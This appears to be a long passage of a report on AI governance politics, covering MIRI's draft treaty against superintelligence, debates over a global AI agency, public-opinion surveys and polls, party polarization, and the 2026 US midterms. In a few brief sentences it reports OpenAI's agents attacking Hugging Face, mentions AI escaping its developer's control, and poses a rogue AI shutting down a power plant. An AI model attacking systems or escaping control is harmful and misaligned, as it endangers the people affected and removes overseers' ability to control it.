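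The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, does not want such a laboratory for now. It expects superintelligence to kill everyone if people build it with anything like current methods. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limited training runs, tracked AI chips and stopped dangerous research. People could keep using existing AI. The drafters describe the treaty's numerical limits as guesses. They expect that countries might settle inspection details separately with the inspecting agency, as they did with the IAEA under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

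A related treaty text goes further with countries that refuse to join. Members would have to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent superintelligence in countries outside the treaty, so some countries might face pressure to obey a ban they had never accepted. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes the text in a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The same paper points out that Yudkowsky and Soares defend the treaty, and signing it now, much less fully than their claim that superintelligence is dangerous. A reader could accept everything they say about superintelligence and still prefer a different remedy.

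### Different reasons for wanting a global body

Some people want a global body because they believe countries should decide together on matters that affect everyone. They are probably the kind of people who leaned towards international rules in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. At the September meeting, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write the rules within the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. People with this view would want a UN body even if it worked slowly, because it would give every country a say.

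Others mainly fear extinction. They care most about whether an arrangement stops dangerous training, and a private deal between Washington and Beijing could do that better than a vote of 193 countries. Governments of poorer countries often worry that their people will get AI late, at high prices, or in languages they don't speak, so they want a body that spreads the technology.

Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop training stronger models and gave other governments no say. People who fear extinction would be delighted, but people who want countries to decide together would have mixed feelings. A minister in a poor country, for example, might welcome the safety but object that the two richest AI powers had locked in their lead, especially if the deal also barred her country from building a model. She would be pleased if a global body instead built excellent models and gave them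 to everyone, but that would horrify the people who fear extinction.

They disagree about open weights for the same reason. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the biggest risk is the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including between a few countries and the rest, and recommended open models as a remedy (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026)). His company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than American ones. But a treaty like MIRI's couldn't allow anyone to publish a dangerous model, since inspectors couldn't get the copies back.

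The MAGIC proposal combines an international body, a ban and shared benefits, so it has something for each group. But admitting more countries makes it harder to keep secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore include many countries in the ban but let fewer people into the most sensitive research. Poorer countries accepted a similar bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the others gave up building them and received help with peaceful nuclear energy.

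### World government

For libertarians, the worst thing about a global agency is that nobody could escape it. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*, that free countries help bring down totalitarian ones by showing people that they could live better. Under a world government, people would have no other country to compare theirs with. Altman and his colleagues gave libertarians another worry when they wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like "a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

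Internationalists can reply that an inspectorate isn't a government. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites since the early 1960s without governing any country, and the agency OpenAI proposed would leave rules about speech to individual countries. Internationalists can also argue that libertarians should compare such an agency with the alternative, in which the first country or company to reach superintelligence might be able to dominate the world without anyone's consent.

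But the need to keep lowering the computing limit strengthens the libertarian case. An agency that began by watching a few dozen data centres might eventually have to watch ordinary businesses. A treaty that expired unless members renewed it would reduce this danger, though members could keep renewing it out of fear. A libertarian could accept a short pause on very large training runs more easily than a permanent ban.

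### Lost sovereignty and cheating

Nationalists object to foreign officials having any authority over their country, even if those officials use it well. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Kratsios, his science adviser, then told the Security Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and that international bodies should help countries build their own expertise. Russia's deputy envoy also said that each state should decide its own controls.

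They also expect rivals to cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme. The treaty had no inspectors to catch it. Countries did agree on inspections for chemical weapons, but only after difficult negotiations. Ho and colleagues add that governments may fear inspectors will steal their secrets.

Internationalists reply that training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, which are easier to find than a germ laboratory. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring might check large training runs without revealing how a developer built its model. This argument weakens somewhat as developers get more from each chip, and as China makes more chips that outsiders can't count.

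The size of the risk from cheating matters more than whether cheating is possible. The nationalist in the previous section's invented example refused to slow down alone. Suppose an agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, as slowing down alone would, and would raise the risk of Chinese domination by 15 points only if China cheated undetected. He should sign as long as he thinks the chance of undetected cheating is below two in three.

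If he agrees with Aschenbrenner that a secret lead would be decisive, he might put the loss from undetected cheating at 40 points instead. The chance of such cheating would then have to be below one in four. Better inspections could bring the chance below either threshold, so he has a reason to care how well inspectors can count chips. But better inspections wouldn't persuade someone who considers foreign inspectors harmful in themselves.

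### A club of rich states

Poorer countries fear that others will write the rules. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent international AI governance initiatives and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of them. The Security Council would not be a fair substitute, since its permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, as the Stimson Center points out. In 2025 the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, called for the UN to have the central role in governing AI.

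China's envoy, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that AI shouldn't become a "rich countries' and rich people's game". Many poorer countries would agree, but China has its own interest in saying so, because its companies publish the open models that those countries are likely to use.

Ho and colleagues accept part of the complaint. They write that a small group of similar countries can act faster on an urgent risk but may struggle to persuade others to join later. Offering access to AI might help, though countries also need electricity, education and local businesses to use it. If the agency could withdraw access from a country that broke the rules, a poor country would have more to lose than a rich one. Internationalists could answer that poorer countries have little influence over AI companies now, and that a vote in a flawed agency would be an improvement.

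### What exists by late 2026

No international body can yet inspect an AI data centre or stop a training run. The UN has an independent scientific panel of 40 members and a global dialogue for governments, with sessions planned for 2026 and 2027 (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The panel resembles the scientific commission that Ho and colleagues proposed. In September, the panel published an account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at that month's General Assembly debate, up from five statements four years earlier.

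The Security Council had discussed AI before, but its meeting on 23 September was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and secure ways to share warnings. Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, as well as systems for verifying what frontier models can do. Bengio called for a shared definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). These proposals are much more modest than a global agency, but the meeting still ended without an agreement or a limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

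The United States and China have achieved more by talking to each other. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to create a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A nationalist can support this cooperation because it gives foreign officials no authority over American companies. But for someone who fears extinction from AI, a warning channel is useful mainly after something has gone wrong, and it leaves out other countries.

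Rivalry continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Three days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said the same day that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

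After the summit, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither country could easily check whether the other was keeping this promise. The promise is also loose, since an officer who approves each of a machine's suggestions within two seconds is still involved in the decision.

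## Does ideology predict what the public wants?

Senators and think-tank writers usually held firm views about governments and markets before they took up AI. Most voters have thought less about these subjects, so their politics may be a poor guide to the AI rules they want. Two detailed academic surveys seem to disagree. In one, left-right ideology was almost no help in predicting who wanted regulation, while in the other, people's political and cultural outlook helped a good deal.

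### Choosing between random proposals

Lundgren and Tallberg ran their conjoint experiment in December 2025, using online panels of at least 2,000 adults in each of seven countries. They first asked how strongly people agreed, from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". The average answer was 5.3, and Americans averaged 5.4.

Each person then compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at people's safety or innovation, whether their rules came from government authorities or technology firms, and whether those rules were national or international.

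Safety made the biggest difference. People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation (roughly 56% against 44%). They preferred government rules to rules from firms by only 2.9 points, and international rules to national ones by the same margin.

These last two preferences were weak. People chose the first proposal 56% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered more than who wrote the rules. This doesn't distort the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions. The preference for government rules was also 3 to 4 points stronger on the second and third topics people saw than on the first, where it must have been close to zero. Many respondents may have formed a view while answering.

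The averages also hide large differences between countries. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the chance that people would choose a proposal. An asterisk marks changes small enough to be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
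| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |

China and the United States, which have the leading AI laboratories, are the exceptions on international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no overall preference. The two researchers suggest that people's views reflect their country's competitive position, which fits poorer countries' complaint that others will write the rules without them. Chinese respondents also had the strongest preference for government rules, though some people in an authoritarian state may hesitate to say they prefer rules made by anyone else.

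To measure ideology, the researchers asked whether incomes should be more equal, whether businesses should be publicly or privately owned, and whether governments should provide for everyone. They averaged the answers and sorted people into left, centre and right. After allowing for age, education, country and other characteristics, neither the left nor the right differed from the centre by more than a tenth of a point in support for regulation. People who trusted their government a great deal were about a tenth of a point more supportive than those who trusted it little, a difference that could also be due to chance. But people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.6 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

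Ideology also explained little about which proposals people chose. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that the left would prefer government rules more strongly than the right, but the difference was modest.

Beliefs about particular institutions predicted preferences better. People who trusted their government were more likely to choose rules written by governments, and people who trusted technology companies were more open to rules written by firms. In this experiment, internationalists clearly preferred international rules, while people who put national sovereignty first were mostly indifferent to them.

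This is some evidence that people's existing views about institutions matter more than whether they lean left or right, but it is weaker than it looks. Whether countries should cooperate and whether AI rules should be international are nearly the same question. The researchers also asked about cooperation only minutes before showing the proposals, and people like to appear consistent, so their earlier answers may have influenced their later ones. The comparisons involving trust were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not predicted the results in advance.

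Social position made a bigger difference than ideology. The researchers compared an elite group of 1,632 people, who had a university education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. In the elite group, the advantage of safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller, and the advantage of government over firms was 8.6 points larger. Who writes the rules may therefore matter more to people who debate AI policy for a living than to everyone else.

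### An American survey from before ChatGPT

Politics plays a larger role in the other survey's results. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, questioned 3,524 American adults in May 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT came out. They measured four attitudes that they call cultural values. Two are individualism, the belief that people should look after themselves without help or interference from society, and egalitarianism, the desire for more equality between groups. The others are a general dislike of risk and techno-scepticism, which includes the belief that technology has become dangerous and unmanageable.

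The researchers then asked people whether AI should be "regulated by the government". A statistical model without links from the four values to people's views of AI explained 8.4% of the variation in their answers. With those links, the model explained 20.1%.

That is a large improvement for a survey of opinions, but it doesn't measure the effect of politics alone. Individualism is close to distrust of the state, but a techno-sceptic may have any politics. The published comparison adds all four values at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each. Nearly 80% of the variation remained unexplained.

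Conservatives stood out more clearly. They expected less benefit from AI than liberals did and were less willing to see people use it, but they were also less willing to have the government regulate it. In this they resemble the man in the worked example, who worries about accidents but worries more about officials. Policing and weapons were exceptions, where conservatives supported AI more than liberals did.

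This is weak evidence against solution aversion. If conservatives had fitted their view of AI to their dislike of regulation, they should have played down its drawbacks, and they didn't. However, the survey measured how much benefit they expected from AI, and someone can expect little benefit without expecting a catastrophe.

### Why the two surveys disagree

The wording of the questions probably explains a lot. A libertarian can agree that "AI requires regulation" and mean industry standards or court rulings. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals encouraged this reading because they included regulation by technology firms. The American question named the government, so it also measured people's views of the government. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked the same people whether AI should be "carefully managed", far more agreed than supported government regulation.

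The two teams also measured politics differently. The American respondents rated themselves from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, which reflects loyalty to a political side as well as opinions. Lundgren and Tallberg used only economic questions. A Republican who shares Hawley's concern for workers might call himself a strong conservative but score in the centre or on the left of their index.

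Their ideology result also pools data from all seven countries. Support for public ownership doesn't mean the same thing in China as in Texas, and averaging across countries could hide a real difference between American conservatives and liberals.

Finally, the surveys were more than four years apart. In 2021 few people had used a chatbot, and a Democrat had just become president, which may have made conservatives warier of federal regulation. By December 2025 many more people had experience with AI, and Trump was in office.

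A survey that gave each wording to a random half of one American sample would show how much the wording matters. Without such a survey, recent American polls at least show that time alone did not close the party gap, which still appeared in 2026 whenever pollsters asked about the government's performance.

### How the party gap changes with the question

Four polls from 2026 show how much the gap varies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and published the results as *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed in October, as did a poll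 by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

| What people said | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation should put the public interest before innovation | 83% | 82% | 77% | 6 points | Balara |
| They want more regulation of AI | 74% | 56% | 61% | 13 points | Navigator Research |
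| The US should coordinate with other countries on AI | about 60% | 50% | about 40% | about 20 points | Balara |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 72% | 53% | 24 points | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | – | about 50% | about 25 points | Los Angeles Times |
| Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | 73% | – | 8% | 65 points | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

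The 6-point gap on the first question is hardly larger than the sampling error for groups of this size. The question is also easy to agree on, because few people want to put innovation ahead of the public interest when they don't have to give anything up to protect it.

Republicans were less likely to say the government had done too little than to say they wanted more regulation. The polls came from different organisations seven months apart, so the comparison is rough. A plausible reason for the difference is that asking what the government has done invites people to judge the president, and a Republican who wants stricter rules may hesitate to say that Trump has failed to provide them.

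Naming the politicians widens the gap to 65 points. That was still the smallest party gap among the eight issues in the Annenberg survey, where the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. Nearly a quarter of people thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI, more than on any other issue.

Republicans and Democrats are about 20 points apart on coordinating with other countries on AI, a gap no larger than the one over what the government has done. Most people in both parties think the government has done too little, so a politician from either party can support stronger rules without offending most of her own voters. On coordination, however, most Democrats are in favor and about 60% of Republicans are opposed, so a Republican who proposes working with foreign governments would be going against most of her voters.

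This may also explain why Lundgren and Tallberg found no overall American preference on international rules. Fox News found American voters almost evenly split, with 51% for coordination and 49% for acting alone. The split seems to come partly from two opposing camps, not just from indifference.

Opinions on AI governance differ more by what people expect from AI than by party. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of those who thought AI's effect on the country would be very negative said the government had done too little, against 43% of those who thought it would be very positive. The 40-point gap compares the two extremes, and only 7% of respondents, about 90 people, were in the optimistic group. Still, the result is consistent with Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that seeing AI as a risk mattered far more than ideology.

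Some people may get both their fear of AI and their wish for regulation from one party's media, but voters don't seem to have settled on a party to follow yet. In the October poll, about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it.

### Whom people would trust with powerful AI

People who want more rules may still disagree about who should be in control. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, run through the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. When asked to rate out of 10 how important it was for somebody to oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% gave at least a 6 and 48% gave a 10.

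The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose one of the other options, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

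This happened even though most people in the same survey wanted the United States to lead the world in AI and were worried that China might. The two views are consistent if people want America to lead but also want whoever runs the technology to share control of it. They may also like the word "partnership", which suggests cooperation without naming anyone they distrust.

The researchers treat "none of the above" as no opinion, but some people who chose it may have been rejecting every option. When Navigator Research asked Americans whom they trusted to regulate AI, 17% said they trusted none of the people or institutions on its list.

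Sargent and colleagues didn't include party or ideology in their analysis of who chose what, so the study can't show whether Republicans and Democrats differed. They did include one nationalist concern, worry about Chinese leadership, scored out of 10. Each extra point was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above", so someone five points more worried than an otherwise similar person had about twice the odds. More worried people were also more likely to choose private firms, but they weren't significantly less likely to choose a multinational partnership.

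People who considered monitoring important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership and less likely to choose private firms. So an American who fears both China and AI may be drawn towards her own government because of China and towards an international body because of AI.

The study is often a poor guide to views on regulation, because operating AI is different from overseeing it. Someone might want federal inspectors to test OpenAI's models without wanting federal employees to run them. The answers are more relevant to proposals for a national AGI project or a shared laboratory. On those proposals, Americans seem more open to sharing control than supporters of a national project would like.

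The Navigator poll came closer to asking about oversight, and it found less enthusiasm for international bodies. Respondents could choose up to three institutions they trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and industry got 48%, and a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration got 33%. AI companies and an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, each got 21%. The RAND survey didn't offer independent experts or a new agency as options, and it didn't mention the United Nations, so people who chose a partnership in that survey might have preferred independent experts.

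Trust also depends on who is in office. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, a little over half of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with a little over a third of Democrats. Yet Democrats were keener on regulation than Republicans in the 2026 polls, even though they had less faith in the government that would carry it out. Progressives such as Sanders have the same difficulty, which is one reason independent experts may appeal to people in both parties.

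### Licences, open models and public ownership

Polls provide much less evidence about the specific designs that politicians argue over. The closest option to a licensing regime is the FDA-like agency in the Navigator poll, which 33% chose. But people who chose it may have been thinking of an expert agency in general, and those who left it out may have liked three other institutions more. The result therefore doesn't show that 33% support licensing or that a majority oppose it.

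Support for testing before release seems to be broader. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about seven in ten Americans wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems. Testing amounts to a licence only if a model has to pass before release. Pollsters could usefully ask what should happen after a model fails, and whether that should change if officials took a year to decide.

Open weights are harder to ask about because most people would need an explanation of the term before they could answer. Neither Lundgren and Tallberg nor O'Shaughnessy and colleagues included them. The explanation could easily decide the result, since a pollster who mentioned only that small businesses could use open weights would probably get a different answer from one who mentioned only that criminals could. A fair question would have to mention both and would probably still leave many people unsure.

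Survey questions about public ownership have a similar problem. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether businesses in general should be public or private, but they used the answer only as part of their ideology index. The RAND survey's question about the US government operating AI covers only control. A single question about whether the public should own half of the largest AI companies, as Sanders proposes, couldn't separate people who want yearly payments from people who want control.

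In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people preferred government rules to company rules for AI in policing and war, but had no clear preference for AI at work. Their preference for international rules was also largest for war, at 5 points, compared with about 2 points for policing and work. Because preferences varied by use, opinions about frontier models may differ too, and it would be risky to guess them from these results.

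### How much the answers are worth

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. This could inflate support for the claim that "AI requires regulation", because disagreeing takes more effort and the statement offers no alternative. Lundgren and Tallberg's results show signs of this tendency. People rated even the least popular combination, national rules written by technology firms to promote innovation, at about 4.5 out of 7, which is above neutral. Chinese respondents rated every proposal more highly than people elsewhere did, which the researchers attribute to how Chinese respondents use the scale.

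Agreement bias can also create a false connection between two opinions. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulation was more closely correlated with internationalism (0.23) than with seeing AI as a risk (0.11), where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But the questions about regulation and internationalism both asked people to agree or disagree on the same scale, and the question about risk did not. Someone who agrees with most statements would therefore look like an internationalist who favours regulation. People who must choose between two proposals can't agree with both, so the choices in the experiment are better evidence than the ratings.

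Knowledge of AI was also low. Only about 23% of people correctly answered all three of Lundgren and Tallberg's easy multiple-choice questions, one of which was to pick out Anthropic as an AI company from a list that also included the shipping company Maersk. Those who did were more favourable to regulation and had a stronger preference for government rules over company rules. Teaching other people about AI might not lead them to the same views, because knowledgeable people differ from others in many ways.

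About four in ten people also failed an attention check. Excluding them left the results much the same, so careless answers probably made the preferences look slightly weaker than they were.

Sponsors can influence a poll through their choice of questions as well as through biased wording. Navigator Research is a progressive project that also publishes advice on political messages, so it has an interest in finding popular positions for Democrats. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger rules on advanced AI, reported in 2023 that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. The October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, which don't campaign for such rules, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it too slow. The questions differ, but the similar results suggest that the public's unease is not an artifact of the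 institute's poll.

Polls also measure strong and weak opinions alike. In the Navigator survey, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but only 21% put AI among the five most important issues for the president and Congress to focus on. That share had tripled since December 2025 but was still far below the 61% who chose inflation and the cost of living. A voter who wants AI regulation but cares more about the price of food can easily vote for a candidate who opposes regulation.

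## Are the parties dividing over AI?

Voters who trust neither party on AI can still adopt the position of the one they usually support. They may follow a party cue, a signal of where a party or its leader stands, without weighing the policy. New issues have few such cues. Since 2024, Republicans and Democrats seem to have moved apart in how they see AI companies, and rivalry with China may be dividing them too, but they still differ much less over whether to regulate AI at all.

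### How a new issue becomes partisan

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how American state legislators dealt with AI between 2019 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. The people who answered were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

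About two-thirds of these legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed about how to regulate it. 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans wanted lighter oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself.

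Jacobson and colleagues describe four triggers that can make an issue partisan. One is how people define the problem. Racial bias in software revives an old argument between the parties, but secrecy about how the software works doesn't. Another is the policy tool, since Republicans object more to a bigger government than to a duty to inform people. A third is who takes part. Republicans in the survey thought it far more important to listen to private companies than Democrats did. Finally, an issue can take on the politics of the policy area where it ends up, along with that area's committees, agencies and lobby groups. In the survey, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought police use of AI carried more risk than benefit, but the parties were only three points apart on driverless cars.

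Legislators in Idaho got round all four triggers in 2019, when they became the first in the country to regulate software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters of the bill began by warning about racial bias, but one representative replied that no such bias existed. The state's association of criminal defence lawyers also objected, because it thought the real unfairness lay in cash bail, which the software could replace. The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then argued instead that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each fact about a defendant.

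Chaney's original bill required proof that the software was free of bias, which is hard to provide. He agreed to drop that requirement after the bill narrowly passed committee. The final version instead opened all documents about the software to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

The head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade body for companies that insure bail, helped draft the bill. Those companies would lose business if judges released more people without bail, so a Republican could protect an established industry by voting for regulation. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union also described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Her side could present the bill as a rule for how the government uses technology instead of another fight about crime. The legislature passed the bill unanimously.

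All four things changed during one debate, so nobody can tell from Idaho which of them mattered. The bail companies' support might have been enough by itself in a Republican-dominated legislature.

Two Colorado bills make a better comparison. In 2021, a bill on the use of AI in setting insurance prices passed on party lines. Ten insurance associations opposed it, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. In 2022, some Republicans voted for a bill that restricted facial recognition in schools and policing. Six academics had supported it, and the only opposing witnesses came from the security industry. But the 2021 bill regulated private companies while the 2022 bill limited the government, so someone who distrusts the state could have opposed the first and supported the second whether or not academics were involved.

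Early agreement may also not last. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties voted to require employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the parties liked the weak rule for different reasons. Republicans may have hoped it would prevent stronger ones, while Democrats may have seen it as a first step towards them.

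None of these laws concerned frontier models. A model escaping its developer's control is a new problem that neither party is identified with, which should help people agree. But licensing is the kind of policy that divided the legislators, and AI companies lobby far more than they did in 2022. Rivalry with China also makes AI a national security issue, and Republicans in the survey were much more comfortable than Democrats with military uses of AI.

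### Signs that the parties are moving apart

The market research company Harris Poll and the news outlet Axios rank the reputations of 100 well-known companies. According to The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also grew in the same direction for Nvidia, Meta and X. The newspaper concludes that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, a much stronger claim than these scores support. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

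The gap between the parties was only 1 point for Anthropic, although Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. If Republicans had copied the president, they should have liked Anthropic less than Democrats did. Perhaps few had heard about the dispute, or perhaps it only cancelled out the warmth they would otherwise have felt towards Anthropic, as they did towards other AI companies. The poll also measured reputation rather than views on regulation, and a person can admire OpenAI and still want the government to inspect it.

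Trump's voters disagree about whether to put AI safety ahead of competing with China. In POLITICO's *Poll* from May 2026, 54% of those who don't identify with his MAGA movement preferred to make sure AI is safe and well regulated, even if China then developed it faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42% for safety and 42% for beating China even if that meant fewer safeguards. 55% of MAGA voters said Trump's administration had done enough to keep the United States ahead, compared with 43% of his other voters and 26% of Harris's.

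These differences may come from party cues, since the White House has talked mostly about beating China and MAGA voters presumably listen to it most closely. But people who already worried about China may also have been more likely to join the movement.

By September, 63% of Americans in another Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). They were split on whether slowing down was acceptable if the country might fall behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead. Like the nationalist in the earlier example, a person can believe in the danger and still think Chinese domination would be worse. It would look more like fitting if the people who most wanted to race also gave the lowest estimates of the danger.

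### Republican voters and the White House

Most of Trump's voters don't share his administration's dislike of AI regulation. In Politico's May poll, only 13% of them said the federal government should stay out and let the market decide. About three in four wanted it either to impose strict rules or to set broad principles for companies to work out. Ball, a former White House adviser, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying this idea" that no regulation is best.

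The conservative Institute for Family Studies looked for the same gap in Republican states. For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people, including large samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Nationwide, about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 69% wanted major fines for a company whose system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Trump and Harris voters both strongly supported regulation. In September 2025, the institute had also found overwhelming support for penalties on AI companies, using a different sample and polling company.

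Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment. They told each person that a Democratic or Republican candidate had taken one of three positions, chosen at random, and asked whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Support for liability helped candidates of both parties. In the most Republican states, Republican candidates lost support among Trump voters for backing preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules.

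The institute openly opposes preemption. Its pollsters tried to word their questions neutrally, but their summaries are more one-sided than their results. The institute's article about the survey is titled *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, but Republicans in those states barely penalised candidates who wanted faster permits for data centre power. Toscano and Stone write that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners" for politicians, although they found that Republicans in Democratic states preferred candidates who supported preemption.

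Axios and Politico have no declared position on AI law, but a divided party makes a better story than a united one. The wording of the polls may have affected the results more than who paid for them. In Politico's poll, 59% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to set the rules and 24% preferred the states, which seems to show support for preemption. But when the institute asked whether states should be free to regulate AI, 62% of voters said yes. Many people probably want the federal government to regulate AI without stopping their state from doing so too.

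### What the midterms showed

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, while pro-AI political groups struggled to turn their money into victories. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

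Pollsters disagree widely about how much the issue mattered. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, cite an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan put the share of people who said AI had driven their vote at 1%, the lowest of any option.

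Both numbers could be right. A voter can rate several issues as major factors, but Buchanan seems to have counted only the issue that mattered most. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes data centres as a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. The television networks have often shared one exit poll, though, so the CBS figure may not be separate evidence.

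The economy and Trump probably decided more votes than AI did. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on the president, and voters who thought the economy was bad favoured Democrats. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that an investment analyst told Reuters the election looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, but that is hard to reconcile with how voters ranked the issues.

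In a Hart Research exit poll, voters in battleground races preferred Democrats on data centres by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, which publicised the poll, wants Democrats to treat the issue as a winning one. Some of those voters would have preferred Democrats on almost any issue that year.

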